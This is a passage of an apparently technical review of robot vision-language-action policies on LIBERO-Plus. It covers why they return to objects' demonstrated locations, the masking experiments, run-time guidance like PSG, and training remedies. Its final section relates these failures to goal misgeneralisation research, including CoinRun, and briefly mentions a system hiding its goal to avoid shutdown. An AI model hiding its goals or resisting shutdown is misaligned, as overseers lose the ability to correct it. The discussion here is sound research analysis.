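| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
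| Instruction to action tokens | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Between images and instruction | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

On Spatial, Object and Goal, π0.5 does not need the direct route when nothing has moved. With the direct route alone, it succeeds on Goal about as often as it would by guessing among ten tasks. The direct route may therefore carry a remembered location in some Object scenes but be unable to select a task in general.

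The Long results make these experiments harder to interpret. Blocking both sets of connections left success at 71.5%, while blocking only the exchange between images and instruction reduced it to zero. If each block only removed useful information, removing more should not help. The instruction tokens, cut off from the images, may have passed misleading information to the action tokens that they would never pass in normal use.

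The two routes in π0.5 also aren't fully separate. The instruction tokens already contain information from the images when the action tokens use them, so the direct route isn't purely linguistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the image route may also carry remembered locations. By blocking each set of connections, they show that the two have opposite effects on π0.5 after a swap, and they use the same masks to build a run-time correction. But they don't show that one route contains only grounding and the other only memory.

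With OpenVLA, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found that either block reduced success to zero on all four suites, even with every object in its usual place. Nobody has yet run blocking experiments with moved objects on OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA or SmolVLA, so the evidence that these policies follow the scene comes only from their behaviour.

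## Which training and run-time changes reduce the failure

Several changes to training or sampling help π0.5 reach moved objects. In the Object suite's Position test, the two strongest raise its reach rate from 22% to 53% in one case and 79% in the other. With either change, the robot still misses some objects in every episode and often fails to finish the task after a correct reach.

### Broader pretraining

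π0 and π0.5 are the closest thing to a test of pretraining, since both start from PaliGemma and learn from the same LIBERO demonstrations. Their original LIBERO scores differ by only 2.5 points, but the gap is much wider on the Position test. Averaged over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, Zhang and colleagues recorded a reach rate of 62.6% for π0.5 and 37.6% for π0. The success rates were 31.7% and 7.5%.

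Pretraining is the likely cause, because the π0 and π0.5 base models already differ in visual grounding before any LIBERO training. It is much less clear which part of the pretraining mattered. π0.5's pretraining added robot recordings from many homes and web images with captions, questions and labelled object positions. Practice at locating named objects could plausibly preserve visual grounding. But π0.5 also learned to predict the next subtask in words, as Tsagkas and colleagues note, and the released LIBERO versions differ too. π0 takes the robot's own state as an extra input and predicts 50 movements at a time, whereas π0.5 predicts ten.

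The two models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the cause. To do that, researchers would need to pretrain several copies of one network, leaving a different ingredient out of each, and then fine-tune them all identically.

Pretraining on a large amount of robot data is evidently not enough to prevent the failure. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were both pretrained this way, yet they reached for the demonstrated location in almost every Object episode.

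Model size doesn't explain the difference well either. The 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT and the much smaller SmolVLA failed about equally often on the Object suite. π0.5, whose starting model has 3 billion parameters, did better than both.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested the effect of model size more directly by training one VLA, ABot-M0, with different vision-language models inside it. On the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, average success was 80.6% with 0.8 billion parameters, 84.1% with 2 billion, 85.5% with 4 billion and 83.8% with 9 billion. They trained each version only once, so the drop at 9 billion may be chance. The test is also weak evidence about remembered locations, because the training data already included randomised scenes.

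### Demonstrations with more variety

The obvious remedy is to show the robot objects in more places. Fei and colleagues used the software behind LIBERO-Plus to generate more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them, starting from the version that covers all four suites:

| Test | Before | After | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
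| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

The extra data nearly solved the camera problem but removed only about a quarter of the Layout failures. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the demonstrations came from the same software as the test, so the policy had practised similar changes. The gain could also have come mostly from the variants that only add objects.

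A comparison across benchmarks also suggests that varied demonstrations help. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports scores for π0.5 and for FastWAM, a world-action model without large-scale robot pretraining. On LIBERO, moving from the original scenes to the Layout test lowered FastWAM's success rate by 36.9 points and π0.5's by 11.2. On RoboTwin, the drops were 8.0 points for FastWAM and 21.6 for π0.5. One explanation is that RoboTwin's demonstrations, unlike LIBERO's, vary object positions enough to teach FastWAM to find objects that have moved. The Layout changes in the two benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence.

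Training on displaced objects could teach a policy to locate them, or it could just add remembered places. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, use a formula that helps to explain why both are possible. They measure what demonstrations can teach by the conditional mutual information

I(d; e | s)

where d is a decision, s is an easy cue, and e is the evidence that ought to determine the decision. The value is the amount of information that e adds about d once s is known. In the soup task, d could be the arm's destination, s the word "soup", and e the can's position in the image. If the can always stands in one place, the word already gives the destination and the image adds 0 bits. A thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would still add 0 bits.

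If the can is in each of four places equally often in the demonstrations, the image adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about its location, so a policy can no longer fit the demonstrations without using the image. But it could still memorise four destinations and use the image only to choose among them. To rule this out, a test has to put the can somewhere between or beyond those four places.

The evidence is mixed on whether extra demonstrations teach a policy to reach for an object anywhere or only at the added locations. In *AxisGuide*, SmolVLA succeeded mostly near clusters of demonstrated positions, which fits the second possibility. In an experiment by Tsagkas and colleagues, π0.5 performed almost perfectly when objects started at random positions in both training and testing. Covering the table densely with demonstrations seems more likely to teach a general reach than adding a few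 new locations, but neither experiment tested positions outside the trained area.

### Getting more from the same demonstrations

Collecting robot data is expensive, so some researchers try to get more out of existing recordings. An ordinary demonstration shows only the right movement for an instruction. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates negative examples by pairing a recorded movement with a different instruction. For example, a recording of someone fetching the soup becomes a negative example for "pick up the butter".

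They use these examples to train a network, D_rel, that estimates whether a movement suits the instruction. A second network, D_adv, estimates whether a movement came from the expert or from the policy. Together they supply a reward:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

Kondoh and colleagues treat a relabelled pair of instruction and movement as unlabelled instead of wrong when both parts have changed, because many tasks begin with similar movements and some of these pairs may be correct by accident. The policy then learns from the original demonstrations again, with more weight on movements that the reward favours, so the robot doesn't have to collect any new data.

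| Suite | Position test, π0.5 → CounterAlign | Task test | Changed object appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 19% → 51% | 10% → 26% | 89% → 80% |
| Goal | 29% → 41% | 17% → 46% | 90% → 82% |
| Spatial | 53% → 60% | 55% → 63% | 99% → 98% |
| Long | 6% → 11% | 17% → 29% | 66% → 64% |

These are large gains for a method that adds no new object positions, and they come with some loss when objects change colour, texture or size. The gains don't clearly show that the policy became better at locating objects, because in half of the Object suite's Position tasks it could succeed by going to the suite's other demonstrated location. Reach rates for the other five tasks would help settle this, but the benchmark scores are success rates.

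Liu, Sima and colleagues change the demonstrations in three ways. They insert a distracting object into the wrist camera's image, away from the path of the grasp. They write more detailed instructions, such as which part of a mug the hand should grip. They also add pieces of random or failed attempts, labelled with what the arm did. On 50 real pick-and-place cases, these changes together raised π0.5's success rate from 42% to 84%. Each change alone gave 52% to 56%, while adding image noise or hiding parts of the input gave 44%.

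None of the three changes moves the requested object, and the real-robot trials do not count returns to a demonstrated location. The closest evidence is an offline score that combines two measurements: R, how much a policy's movement changes when it shouldn't, and S, how much of a required change it makes. The visual edits include adding a distracting object, which should not affect the movement, and moving the target, which should. The score is

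2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

For visual edits, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.62. This may not reflect better handling of moved objects, because R could account for much of the rise. If S had been 0.45 all along, a policy could have improved by this amount just by no longer reacting to distractors.

Tsagkas and colleagues change the network instead. Their policy, w²VLA, keeps its vision-language model frozen and uses it to compare the object's name with each patch of the image. The result is a map of where the object probably is:

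m = softmax(V · e / 0.05)

where V holds the patch descriptions and e is the description of the name. The map enters the movement network separately from the skill, such as "rotate". During training, they also hide the ordinary visual features half of the time, so the network has to rely more on the map. On the SO-101 arm, w²VLA could rotate a banana after demonstrations of rotating only a carrot, which π0.5 could not. This design directly targets the missing link between an object's location and the movement. The skill-transfer experiment is not a test of a single remembered location, however, because the objects already started at random positions in the demonstrations.

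### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could in principle correct the failure, because an arm that puts butter in the basket when asked for soup earns no reward. But practice on the original scenes doesn't lead to that mistake. RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning and predates LIBERO-Plus, scored 74.2% on the final Layout test, the same as OpenVLA-OFT.

Software for practising on the altered scenes now exists. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* contains instructions for training OpenVLA-OFT on both benchmarks, but no results. One of its two algorithms, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same situation and gives each an advantage

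Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

If every attempt fails, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing. This is a serious obstacle for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 0.6% of the Object suite's Position episodes. π0.5 succeeds in 16.6% and would be a better starting point. For either model, a high score after training on the test scenes would not show that the policy can handle other displacements.

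### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Zhang and colleagues developed Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which leaves π0.5's weights unchanged. Their masking experiments had shown that the instruction's influence through the image helps the arm find the object, while its direct influence on the movement pulls the arm to the demonstrated location. PSG strengthens the first influence and removes the second.

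At each of the ten flow-matching steps that produce a movement, PSG computes two velocities in addition to the usual prediction, v. For one, it stops the main camera's image tokens from using the names of objects in the instruction. For the other, it stops the action tokens from using the instruction directly. Subtracting each from v gives the two effects:

v_g = v − v(without names in the image)

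v_d = v − v(without the direct instruction)

PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a = 5 and b = 1. The next step is the usual one, A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ·ṽ.

Invented numbers for a single direction make this easier to follow. Suppose positive values move the gripper toward the soup's old location and negative values toward the soup. The normal prediction is v = 2, so the arm is heading the wrong way. Without names in the image it would be 3, so v_g = −1. Without the direct instruction it would be 0, so v_d = 2. PSG gives

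ṽ = 2 + 5(−1) − 1(2) = −5

and the movement now points toward the soup. With δ = 0.1, this step changes the planned movement by −0.5.

PSG applies the correction to the six numbers that shift and rotate the gripper, but not to the one that opens or closes it. PSG needs no object coordinates or separate object detector. The extra calculations raise the time per query from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds on a 24 GB graphics card.

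### What the guidance gains and where it fails

In the Object suite's Position test, PSG raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. With PSG, the policy reached the object in 153 more of the 500 episodes and still reached it in every episode where it had before. Average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, with the largest drops on Spatial (2.6 points) and Long (2.4 points).

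Zhang and colleagues chose a and b using some of the episodes from the final test, which could have inflated the result. In the episodes that shared no task or starting state with those, the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%. Repeating the full test with different random noise gave similar gains.

They also varied the two weights over 200 episodes. Each correction helped by itself, and the exact value of a mattered little once both were in use:

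| a | b | Reaches | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 33 |
| 0 | 1 | 75 | 58 |
| 5 | 0 | 89 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 78 |
| 5 | 1 | 105 | 84 |
| 8 | 1 | 107 | 81 |

The gains are uneven across objects. π0.5 never reached the moved milk without PSG but did so in 46 of 50 episodes with it. Even with PSG, it never reached the salad dressing, BBQ sauce or ketchup, and it reached the tomato sauce only once. The BBQ sauce is the clearest case. Attention from its name doesn't single out the bottle, and v_g doesn't reliably point toward it, so making v_g five times stronger can't help. π0 has the same problem with objects in general, and with PSG it reached the object in only six of 500 episodes and never succeeded.

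PSG still often fails when the object has moved more than 30 cm. On Goal, it raised the reach rate at that distance from 24% to 50%, but success only from 6% to 13%. The wine bottle accounts for 39 of the 50 reaches, and the robot didn't complete the task after any of them. On Object, reaches beyond 30 cm rose from 0 to 17 of 246. PSG helped most on Object at 20 to 30 cm, where reaches rose from 16 to 67 of 143.

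PSG can also change what happens after the grasp. When Goal objects were moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached every one even without PSG, but PSG raised success from 47.5% to 85%. PSG strengthens the destination's name as well as the object's, which may have helped the arm place the object. But PSG can also lower success. When the Position test called for the bowl on the stove, π0.5 gripped the bowl first in every episode with or without PSG, but success fell from 84% to 40% with PSG.

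### Strengthening the whole instruction

CAG, an earlier method from Fang and colleagues, also corrects the velocity at run time. It compares the normal prediction with one made without any instruction:

ṽ = v + w(v − v(no instruction))

CAG makes the policy respond more strongly to the whole instruction, including the part that pulls the arm to the old location. In the invented example, if the two effects simply add, their sum is −1 + 2 = 1. With w = 1, CAG would then increase the velocity from 2 to 3 and send the arm toward the old location faster.

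CAG reduced π0.5's reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter in the soup's old place. But it raised reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47. CAG can help when the instruction's useful effect is stronger than its harmful one, but it can't separate the two.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two trained methods. RSS combines a further-trained π0.5 with guidance toward the instruction, and APT pretrains the part of the network that produces movements. The Position and Layout rows give the reach rate, then the success rate, in percent:

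| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with PSG | π0.5 with CAG | RSS | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Object | 22.0 / 16.6 | 52.6 / 40.8 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 78.8 / 54.8 | 12.4 / 10.6 |
| Position, Goal | 75.8 / 33.2 | 87.0 / 40.8 | 66.8 / 26.6 | 66.8 / 30.2 | 64.0 / 7.2 |
| Position, Spatial | 90.0 / 45.2 | 90.0 / 52.4 | 90.0 / 45.8 | 90.4 / 53.2 | 88.4 / 38.6 |
| Layout | 94.5 / 85.8 | 93.7 / 82.5 | 94.6 / 75.9 | 96.2 / 85.4 | 91.3 / 76.7 |
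| Original LIBERO, success only | 96.7 | 95.2 | 87.7 | 96.6 | 96.1 |

CAG lowers success on the original tasks by nine percentage points. Most of the drop is in the Long suite, where success fell from 92.4% to 73.0% overall and from 70% to 8% on one task.

RSS gives the best results on the Object suite with almost no loss on the original tasks. It reached the moved salad dressing in 98% of episodes, which shows that the task was possible even though PSG always failed it. RSS never reached the ketchup or the chocolate pudding. Its reach rate falls to 58.0% under the conservative count, compared with 46.4% for PSG, so some of its reaches may come from memory of the suite's other demonstrated location. RSS and CAG both strengthen the influence of the whole instruction, so RSS's extra training probably accounts for much of its advantage over CAG, but the comparison doesn't test RSS's training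 and guidance separately.

APT does better when the request changes than when the object moves. Its reach rate in the Task test is 50.1%, compared with 44.6% for π0.5, but in the Position test on Object it reached almost nothing except the cream cheese. APT freezes its vision-language model to protect it from robot training, which is evidently not enough if the part that produces movements still relies on familiar locations.

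### The best scores in late 2026

No single method leads on every suite of the Position test. These are success rates, in percent:

| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RageVLA* policy | 94 | 36 | 53 | 51 |
| CounterAlign | 51 | 41 | 60 | 11 |
| RSS | 54.8 | 30.2 | 53.2 | Not tested |
| π0.5 with PSG | 40.8 | 40.8 | 52.4 | Not tested |

RageVLA has by far the best Object and Long scores, while CounterAlign leads on Spatial and, slightly, on Goal. The rows come from different research groups, so differences of a few points mean little. Some Goal and Spatial scenes may be impossible to complete, which would cap those scores.

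On Layout, by contrast, the released π0.5 scores highest in these comparisons, at 85.8% according to Zhang and colleagues and 85.7% according to *ΔWAM*. RSS is close behind at 85.4%, and PSG lowers π0.5's score to 82.5%. So the remedies that help most after a swap don't improve results on Layout, where most displacements are probably shorter and some targets don't move.

An average over all seven LIBERO-Plus conditions can hide a poor Layout score. *ΔWAM* presents a policy that has the best total in its comparison, 87.8%, but scores only 58.4% on Layout. FastWAM, the model its design builds on, scored 60.7% on Layout and 51.5% in total. The improvement in the total came from other conditions, such as image noise and the robot's starting pose.

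The published total of 87.8% is also hard to reconcile with the policy's separate scores. Those scores average about 83% when weighted by the number of variants Ma and colleagues list for each condition, and π0.5 scores higher, at 85.7%. The layout score would have to be about 91% to produce the published total, yet *ΔWAM* describes layout changes as one of the policy's remaining weaknesses.

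## Whether the policy has a wrong goal or lacks a skill

In some cases where π0.5 returns to the demonstrated location, it seems to have the skill but the wrong goal, because a correction at run time is enough to make it reach the requested object. π0's returns look more like a lack of skill, since there is little sign that it can find a moved object by name. The difference matters mainly because it affects which remedies are likely to work.

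### Goal misgeneralisation and failures of ability

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. By their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. If the agent gets stuck or moves at random, its abilities have failed instead.

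*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system counts as capable if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or a small amount of extra training, makes it do the task well. A "goal" here only describes behaviour, so the system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

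Robot policies can also go to the right object and then mishandle it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested a fine-tuned π0 on 50 simulated tasks, many with unfamiliar objects or wording. The gripper came close to the correct object in 84.5% of episodes, but the policy grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. Coming close at any moment is a loose criterion, especially in scenes with few objects. Still, most of these failures can't be cases of reaching for the object's demonstrated location, and more practice at grasping and placing would be the obvious remedy.

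### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

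An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward, which also suggests it wasn't looking for the coin.

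Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was trying to run to the right or to reach the wall where the coin had always stood, since either goal would explain its behaviour. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent could also learn to collect the coin with little further training. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that proposed two goals, "reach the end" and "get the coin". After a person picked the second, 100,000 more training steps raised the collection rate to 71.70%, without any reward from the new levels. The improvement suggests that the agent already had much of the necessary ability.

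### How far the comparison with a robot arm holds

The main similarity is that both policies follow one cue in place of another that always accompanied it in training. The coin was always at the end of the level, just as LIBERO's soup is always in nearly the same place.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles LIBERO more closely. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. If robot policies behave similarly, using the full 5 × 5 cm start regions in LIBERO's Object suite wouldn't be enough to stop them from reaching for an object's old location.

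Unlike the CoinRun agent, a VLA learns by imitation, without a reward. The CoinRun agent earned points for the coin, so its intended goal was part of its training. A VLA's intended goal is in the instruction and the simulator's check for success, but not in the training loss. The definition from Langosco and colleagues requires a reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a VLA, but the broader definition isn't ruled out. Shah and colleagues include an example without reinforcement learning, in which they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns. Gopher then responded "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

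A CoinRun agent has to get past obstacles in levels it has never seen, so its steady progress to the right is good evidence of a consistent aim. A robot arm's movement is much shorter, usually a few tens of centimetres through open space from a familiar starting pose, so there are far fewer chances to see whether it would still head for the same place if something got in the way.

The policy's returns to the demonstrated location show no sign of planning either. That doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, because the CoinRun agents showed it with networks that had no memory of earlier images, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate a learned process of optimisation. But without signs of planning, the returns are poor evidence for the more serious risks that Shah and colleagues discuss, such as a system that hides its goal to avoid being shut down.

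### The argument that a return is a wrong goal

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The arm carries out the return competently.
2. It aims for the demonstrated location and not for the requested object.
3. The policy could have reached the requested object.
4. So the policy's abilities carried over to the new scene, but it used them for an unintended goal.

At least three kinds of policy could produce the same return, and they satisfy different premises:

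| Policy | Competent return | Aims for the old location | Could have reached the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays stored movements | Only from the usual starting pose | No | No |
| Steers to a stored location but can't locate the object | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can locate the object, but the remembered location prevails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is good evidence that these policies can carry out the wrong task from start to finish, although most of it comes from scenes in which nothing had moved. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 completed the scene's usual task in 69.5% of simulated trials and 74.2% of real ones. GR00T N1.7 did so in about 91% of both. In tests where objects were swapped, Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper closed but not how often it lifted the substitute object. If the old location is empty, reaching for it is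 harder to describe as competent, because there is nothing there to pick up.

A policy that replays movements can also make a smooth grasp, so the first premise doesn't establish the second. Langosco and colleagues used a formal test to separate the two. For a path τ, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where R is a possible goal, d is a fixed rule that turns what is immediately ahead into a move, and η is the weight given to each goal or rule beforehand. If p_agent is larger, the path counts as goal-directed.

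The researchers tested this definition on a 20 × 20 grid. A path that went straight from a random start to the goal's old square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered until it met a memorised route and then followed it had a probability of 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows that the definition can separate clear cases, but not that trained networks fall neatly into either group. They also say that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

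The grid suggests a simpler test for robots, which is to vary the arm's starting pose as well as the object's location. A policy that aims for the old location should still reach it, while one that replays movements should miss it. π0's poor results with new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus are some evidence that it doesn't aim for a fixed location, but the objects hadn't moved in that test.

π0.5 isn't simply replaying movements, since it followed the substitute that Chen and colleagues had shifted. But that also makes the second premise less exact, because π0.5 may have been aiming for an object near the old location and not for the location itself. The permeable wall settled a similar question in CoinRun, but the question remains open for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, "do this scene's usual task" describes the behaviour better than any location, because that policy kept to the usual task when the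 request changed.

The third premise, which is the most disputed, combines the ability to find the object with the ability to grasp it in a new place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*. They changed the object, destination or scene in familiar LIBERO tasks, moved the arm to a suitable pose near the right object, and let π0.5 continue by itself. Its grasp success rose from 64.5% to 95.8%.

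Most of the skill came from the policy rather than the convenient starting pose. π0.5 completed 94.5% of the changed tasks in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' full system, which also helps the arm after the policy takes over. When they replaced the policy's movements with a standard descend-and-grasp routine, the rate fell to 38.1%.

The same system raised OpenVLA-OFT from 14.0% to 70.8%, so OpenVLA-OFT also has grasping skills that it normally uses on the wrong object. The skills have gaps, since even with this help OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in only two of 50 trials with a moka pot, while π0.5 succeeded in 49. The simulator gave the system the object's position, so none of these results shows that a policy could have found the object by itself.

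### Different answers for π0 and π0.5

π0.5 meets all three premises for some objects. The run-time correction PSG is enough to make it reach the moved milk in most episodes, which seems to meet the condition that a little tuning should be enough. The masking experiments also support the third premise, because they show that information about the object's position already influences the arm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind "need not imply missing action skills".

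π0 is different, since PSG hardly helps it. It goes confidently to the wrong place, so its returns fit the definition from Langosco and colleagues reasonably well. Under the stricter definition from Shah and colleagues, they look more like a failure of ability, because there is no good evidence that π0 could have found the object. A short round of extra training might change that verdict, if π0 then learned to find moved objects much faster than an untrained policy.

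For π0.5, the answer also varies between objects. The policy apparently can't match the name "BBQ sauce" to the bottle, so it can't be choosing the old location over the bottle's real position.

The salad dressing is harder to classify because RSS reached it and PSG did not. The extra training in RSS may have brought out an ability that π0.5 already had, or it may have taught a new one. Cases like this show why Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, since the classification depends on how much tuning counts as "a little".

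A single episode can also involve both kinds of failure. Even when Zhang and colleagues pushed π0.5 toward distant Goal objects, it completed few of the tasks, so it also lacked skill in the steps after the reach.

### Whether "goal" adds anything

A sceptic could accept all this and still object to the word "goal". The soup was always in the same place in the demonstrations, so the network learned to associate the two and failed when the soup was moved. "A correlation learned from narrow data" seems to describe this fully, without mentioning a goal.

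Some examples from Shah and colleagues strengthen this objection. They suggest that an image classifier that labels any animal in snow as a wolf can be described as having the goal of detecting snow. Their definition may even cover the lookup controller, which competently picks up whatever is at the stored position and needs only a new entry to succeed elsewhere. If a stored position can count as a goal, we learn very little about how a VLA works by saying that it has one.

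Distinguishing a wrong goal from a missing skill helps to predict which remedies will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a model of what earns reward. A better model of the surroundings should reduce failures of ability, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, more grasping practice would help a policy that finds the soup and drops it, but it could make a policy that returns to the soup's old location better at picking up the butter that is now there.

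Experiments on training data fit this prediction. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of the original LIBERO demonstrations in training from 25% to 100%, success after a swap or a changed request stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. On a real UR5e arm, they trained one policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 spread over four layouts. At positions absent from both training sets, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. A policy trained on matched pairs of layouts, with the same instruction but different movements, succeeded in 35.

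It is less clear how much variation a policy needs. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal. Training was more reliable when it concentrated on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result. Ordinary imitation averages its penalty over all recorded steps, so a few demonstrations with moved objects might have too little influence.

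A sceptic can fairly reply that the "narrow data" explanation also predicts that varied data will help. But that explanation doesn't account for why PSG works for the milk and fails for the BBQ sauce, since LIBERO keeps both in nearly fixed places. Explaining the difference requires knowing whether the policy can still locate each object, which is a question about ability that can be asked without mentioning goals. "Wrong goal" is reasonable shorthand for π0.5's returns to the demonstrated location when it can locate the object, but misleading when it can't.

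The word "goal" would be more useful if it helped predict a policy's behavior before testing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Those agents learned from rewards, so it is an open question whether similar predictions would work for robot policies that learn by imitation.
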